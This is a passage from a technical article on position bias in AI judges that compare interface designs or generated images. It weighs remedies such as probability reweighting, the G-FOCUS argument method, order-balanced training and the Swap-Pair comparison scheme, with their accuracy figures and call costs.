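p' = 0.25 × 0.7 / (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.37

The verdict changes to the second page. An uncorrected probability of 0.9 for the first page would become 0.69, so the first page would still win. The first page now needs an uncorrected probability above 0.8 to win, instead of above 0.5.

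If a judge always picks the first page, averaging its verdicts over both orders would give every page the same number of wins, as Liusie and colleagues point out. Reweighting can still recover a preference from the judge's probabilities. For example, the judge might assign the first position a probability of 95% when page X is there and 85% when page Y is. If the first page must exceed 90% to win, X wins in both orders.

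On text summaries, the correction helped most where the bias was strong. Llama2-chat-13B picked the first summary in 18–19% of fluency comparisons, and reweighting raised its accuracy from 61.1% to 67.2%. FlanT5-3B picked the first summary in 39–40%, and its accuracy rose only from 68.2% to 68.8%.

#### Why it does not correct instability

Reweighting adds the same amount, ln α, to the log-odds for the first page in every comparison, so it can remove a consistent bias toward one position but not errors that favour the first page on some pairs and the second on others. InternVL-2.5-38B's reversals on the interface pairs favour the first and second positions almost equally often, so α would probably be close to 1 and most of the reversals would remain.

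*VisionQ* shows the same limit with PriDe, a related correction that estimates a model's preference for each option position and removes it. On 538 questions about research figures, PriDe raised Gemma-4-E4B's accuracy from 47.0% by only 0.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated preference was almost even across positions, so PriDe had little to correct. Averaging the model's log-probabilities over every rotation of the options raised accuracy to 56.7%, but took an average of 2.8 calls per question.

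A developer must also set α again after changing the prompt. Llama2-chat-7B picked the first summary in 41% of comparisons with one prompt about coherence and in 68% with another, so an α that corrects the bias under the first prompt would worsen it under the second.

### Making the judge argue for both designs

G-FOCUS, the method that Jeon and colleagues designed for interfaces, leaves the probabilities alone and divides the comparison into four steps:

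1. The judge infers what both pages want users to do, such as book a haircut.
2. It finds the differences that matter for this goal. For example, page X may ask only for a name and phone number, while page Y also asks for an address.
3. It assumes that X is more persuasive and gives reasons, then does the same for Y.
4. An evaluator ranks the reasons by importance to the goal and picks the design with the stronger case.

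A judge that answers a plain question can choose the second page and then justify that choice. With G-FOCUS, it must argue for both pages before giving a verdict. The screenshots and arguments still appear in some order, so the method can reduce position bias without removing it.

The table compares G-FOCUS with a plain question on the WiserUI-Bench pairs. For one model, it also includes Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. The last two columns are calculated from the published consistency and consistent accuracy.

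| Model and method | Consistency | Consistent accuracy | Accuracy on consistent pairs | Order-averaged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 35.67% | 24.67% | 69.2% | 56.8% |
| GPT-4o, G-FOCUS | 60.33% | 43.33% | 71.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain question | 30.00% | 21.33% | 71.1% | 56.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Self-Refine | 59.67% | 29.67% | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, G-FOCUS | 65.41% | 45.09% | 68.9% | 62.4% |
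| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, plain question | 32.67% | 14.67% | 44.9% | 48.3% |
| Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, G-FOCUS | 49.00% | 26.00% | 53.1% | 51.5% |

GPT-4o's consistent accuracy rose by almost 19 points, mostly because its verdicts became more consistent. Its accuracy on consistent pairs rose only from about 69% to 72%. The method raised the number of pairs GPT-4o judged correctly in both orders from 74 to 130, and the number it judged incorrectly in both orders from 33 to 51. Correct verdicts therefore made up about three-quarters of the increase of 74 consistent pairs.

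Consistency alone is not enough to judge a remedy for order bias. Self-Refine nearly doubled Claude's consistency, but the verdicts that stayed the same when the screenshots swapped places were no more accurate than chance, and accuracy averaged over both orders fell by more than six points.

Multi-agent debate, in which copies of a model argue with each other, was the strongest alternative for GPT-4o. One round gave 48.67% consistency and 30.67% consistent accuracy, but after three rounds these fell to 42.00% and 27.67%.

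Jeon and colleagues also asked 55 people to compare ten pairs of generated interfaces. GPT-4o with G-FOCUS matched their preference on seven pairs, compared with four for debate. Ten pairs are too few to show that one method is better.

GPT-4o still reversed its verdict on about 40% of pairs with G-FOCUS, so a developer who uses the method should still check both orders.

### Changing the model

#### Training on every order

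A developer can also train a judge to give the same answer in every order. *VisionQ* introduces VisionQ-Judge, a version of Gemma-4-E4B trained on 2,687 questions about research figures. For each question, the researchers wrote one preferred response and one rejected response for every wrong option. The responses contain the same sentence of evidence and differ only in the option letter, so the model cannot learn to favour longer or better-written answers.

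The researchers showed each question in every rotation of its options and changed the correct letter to match, which gave 13,394 pairs of responses. They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. They tested it on 538 questions from papers it had not seen in training.

| Training | Accuracy | Answers naming the last option |
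|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 50.7% |
| Original order only | 52.4% | 50.0% |
| One reordered copy of each question | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Every rotation | 61.0% | 43.9% |

The last option was correct on 38.8% of questions, so training more than halved the preference for it but did not eliminate it. Most of the improvement came on questions whose correct answer was not last, where accuracy rose from 40.7% to 54.9%.

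Training on the original order alone barely helped, so reordering seems to matter most. But the training sets also differ in size, which may explain part of the gain. Averaging over all rotations at test time added almost four more points to the trained model's accuracy, so order still affected its answers.

For interface pairs, the equivalent would be to train the judge on each pair in both orders, changing the correct letter to match. Nobody has yet shown how well this would work.

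#### Changing attention between images

Tian and colleagues alter how the images interact inside an existing model. Their method, called SoFt Attention, mixes the usual one-way attention between images with a two-way version:

Blended attention = (1 − λ) × one-way attention + λ × two-way attention

At λ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 1 information can pass fully between the two images in both directions. Values in between let some information from the second image reach the first while keeping the model closer to how it was trained.

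The method needs no training or additional calls, and it raised average accuracy on several multi-image benchmarks by 2–3%. Those benchmarks test question answering about images rather than judgments of which design is better, so the effect on pairwise verdicts is unknown. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

Changing a judge's attention may not help if the judge prefers a label. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B three images numbered 1 to 3, and it picked the last one in 45% of sets. When they reversed the numbers but left the images in place, it picked the last image in only 19% of sets and the image numbered 3, now first, in 66%. Much of the apparent preference for the last position was therefore a preference for the number 3.

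### When another design changes the winner

A developer with several candidate designs might show them all in one prompt to save calls. The winner can then depend on which other designs are present, even those with no chance of winning.

*One Worse Image Flips the Winner* tests whether adding a worse image changes which image the judge picks as the winner. For each prompt, the researchers took the three generated images that people had ranked highest and added a fourth. The same judge had to have rated the fourth image at least one point lower than the top two, and to have preferred each of those two to it in both orders. They repeated this with up to fifty different worse images, one at a time, and recorded whether the winner was always the same. As a control, they used the same number of nearly identical copies of one worse image.

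In 40.1% of sets, Qwen3-VL-8B's choice of winner depended on which worse image was added, compared with 9.0% for the copies. Across five open judges, this gap was 22 to 31 percentage points. The added image almost never won. When the winner changed, the judge had usually switched between the original three images. For example, adding a broken salon page might make the judge switch from page A to page B.

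These figures describe what can happen over fifty attempts. Adding a single image to the original three changed Qwen3-VL-8B's choice in 26.8% of cases when the image was worse, 26.2% when it was a copy and 22.4% when it was a plain grey square. The judge seems to be sensitive to any addition, at least when the leading candidates are close. The difference for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points when the candidates were ones that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth.

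Averaging over different orders still left a difference of 26.3 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. The judgments of Claude Opus 5.5, the only closed model in the study, changed no more with worse images chosen for Qwen than when the same question was repeated. But the researchers could not search for images that would affect Claude specifically, so this result doesn't show that it is immune.

#### Comparing only two at a time

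The proposed solution, Swap-Pair, shows the judge at most two images at a time. It compares every pair in both orders and adds the log-odds. This reduced the difference between worse images and copies to at most 1.4 points on all five judges.

Picking a winner from the pairs can still go wrong if the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose salon page A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, and A wins on the total strength of its comparisons. A fourth page, D, then beats A but loses to B and C. When wins are counted, B and C now have two each and A has one, so A loses its lead although no comparison among the original three has changed.

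Swap-Pair avoids this by removing any page if a single rival beats both that page and every page it beats. Here C beats D and also beats A, the only page that D beats, so Swap-Pair removes D, and A wins as before. The paper proves that adding such a page cannot change the winner if the comparisons among the other pages stay the same.

### What happened when a reward used one order

Position bias can also affect a model trained on the judge's verdicts. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* compares several ways of using Qwen3-VL-8B to select and train on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image generator. The generator produced eight images per prompt. The one-order method compared each of the 28 pairs once, always showing the lower-numbered image first.

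During training, the first image won 62.5% of these comparisons. The average reward therefore fell from 0.625 for image 1 to 0.376 for image 8, although an image's number is unrelated to its quality. With Swap-Pair, the average was 0.50 for every image number.

The researchers first measured the effect on selection by having the judge pick one image from each of 256 groups of eight. They scored the picks with HPSv2.1, a separate model that predicts human preferences. A score of 100% means the judge always picked the image HPSv2.1 rated highest, and 0% means it did no better than a random pick. The last column comes from a separate test on 128 groups.

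| Method | Calls per group | Share of the possible gain | Pick changes after reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each image alone | 8 | 43.1% | 0% |
| All eight in one prompt | 1 | 47.5% | 62.5% |
| All eight, averaged over eight orders | 8 | 58.0% | 25.0% |
| Every pair, one order | 28 | 47.7% | 48.4% |
| Every pair, both orders, disagreement is a tie | 56 | 56.1% | 15.6% |
| Swap-Pair | 56 | 64.2% | 0% |

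(The 62.5% in the table is unrelated to the share of comparisons won by the first image.)

The one-order method was 16.4 points below Swap-Pair (calculated from unrounded figures). It used 28 times as many calls as showing all eight images in one prompt but was hardly better. Asking in both orders and counting disagreements as ties recovered about half of the loss. In a related test, 45% of close pairs became ties under that rule, and adding up the judge's confidence broke many of those ties.

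Using only one order did less harm to training. The researchers compared each trained generator with the original on 1,200 prompts and counted how often HPSv2.1 preferred the trained generator's image. The rate was 62.6% with the one-order reward and 66.4% with Swap-Pair, a difference of 3.8 points. With 24 training runs per method instead of 16, the difference was 3.4 points.

A likely reason is that position bias directly favours low-numbered images in selection, but in training it rewards different content from one prompt to the next. Much of the error in training may therefore average out, as it does when a developer ranks tools in random order. The researchers say their results fit this explanation but do not prove it.

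The training results also suggest that showing the pair in a second order helps less if the developer keeps only the verdicts. Counting disagreements between the two orders as ties raised the rate from 62.6% to just 63.2%, while adding up the confidence from both orders raised it to 66.4%. The 3.2-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance, since its interval runs from −0.5 to +6.9 points.

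Five human raters also compared images from the trained generators. They chose the Swap-Pair version over the one-order version in 54.6% of judgments, counting ties as half. The advantage is small, but the interval, from 50.8% to 58.3%, is entirely above 50%.

### What the remedies cost

The table shows how many calls each remedy needs for the 45 pairs among ten salon pages, assuming one call for each G-FOCUS step.

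| Remedy | Calls | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One random order | 45 | Many pairs, if the goal is a ranking |
| Both orders | 90 | Answer probabilities, if the developer adds up confidence |
| Reweighting | 45 | Answer probabilities and a balanced sample to set α |
| G-FOCUS, one order | 180 | Nothing |
| G-FOCUS, both orders | 360 | Nothing |
| A judge trained on every order | 45 | Labelled pairs and a model that the developer can train |
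| Blended attention | 45 | Access to the model's internals |
| Swap-Pair, to find only the best page | 18–90 | Answer probabilities and a first guess at the winner |

Reweighting takes the fewest extra calls to correct a judge with a steady lean, because the developer can set α on the same 45 comparisons if their order is random. A set that small gives only a rough estimate, so a separate sample is safer. For an unstable judge, it is better to use the extra calls to show each pair in the second order.

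Swap-Pair can stop early when the developer needs only a winner. The judge compares a likely winner with each of the other nine pages in both orders, which takes 18 calls. If that page beats all of them, no other result can change the outcome. If it loses, the strongest page that beat it becomes the next candidate. In the 256 groups of eight images, this took an average of 24.3 calls, including one for the first guess, instead of 56, and it always picked the same image as the full method. In 4.3% of groups, every comparison was needed. A full ranking, or a reward for every image, still requires all 56 calls.

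Swap-Pair's short calls add up during training. A step took 81.2 seconds, compared with 43.6 seconds when the judge saw all eight images in one prompt. But the faster method did not catch up with more time. After 7.3 hours on one graphics processor, the generator trained with it beat the original generator on 58.6% of prompts, while the one trained with Swap-Pair had reached 66.4% after 4.5 hours. The one-order reward also did worse than Swap-Pair when given the same computing time.
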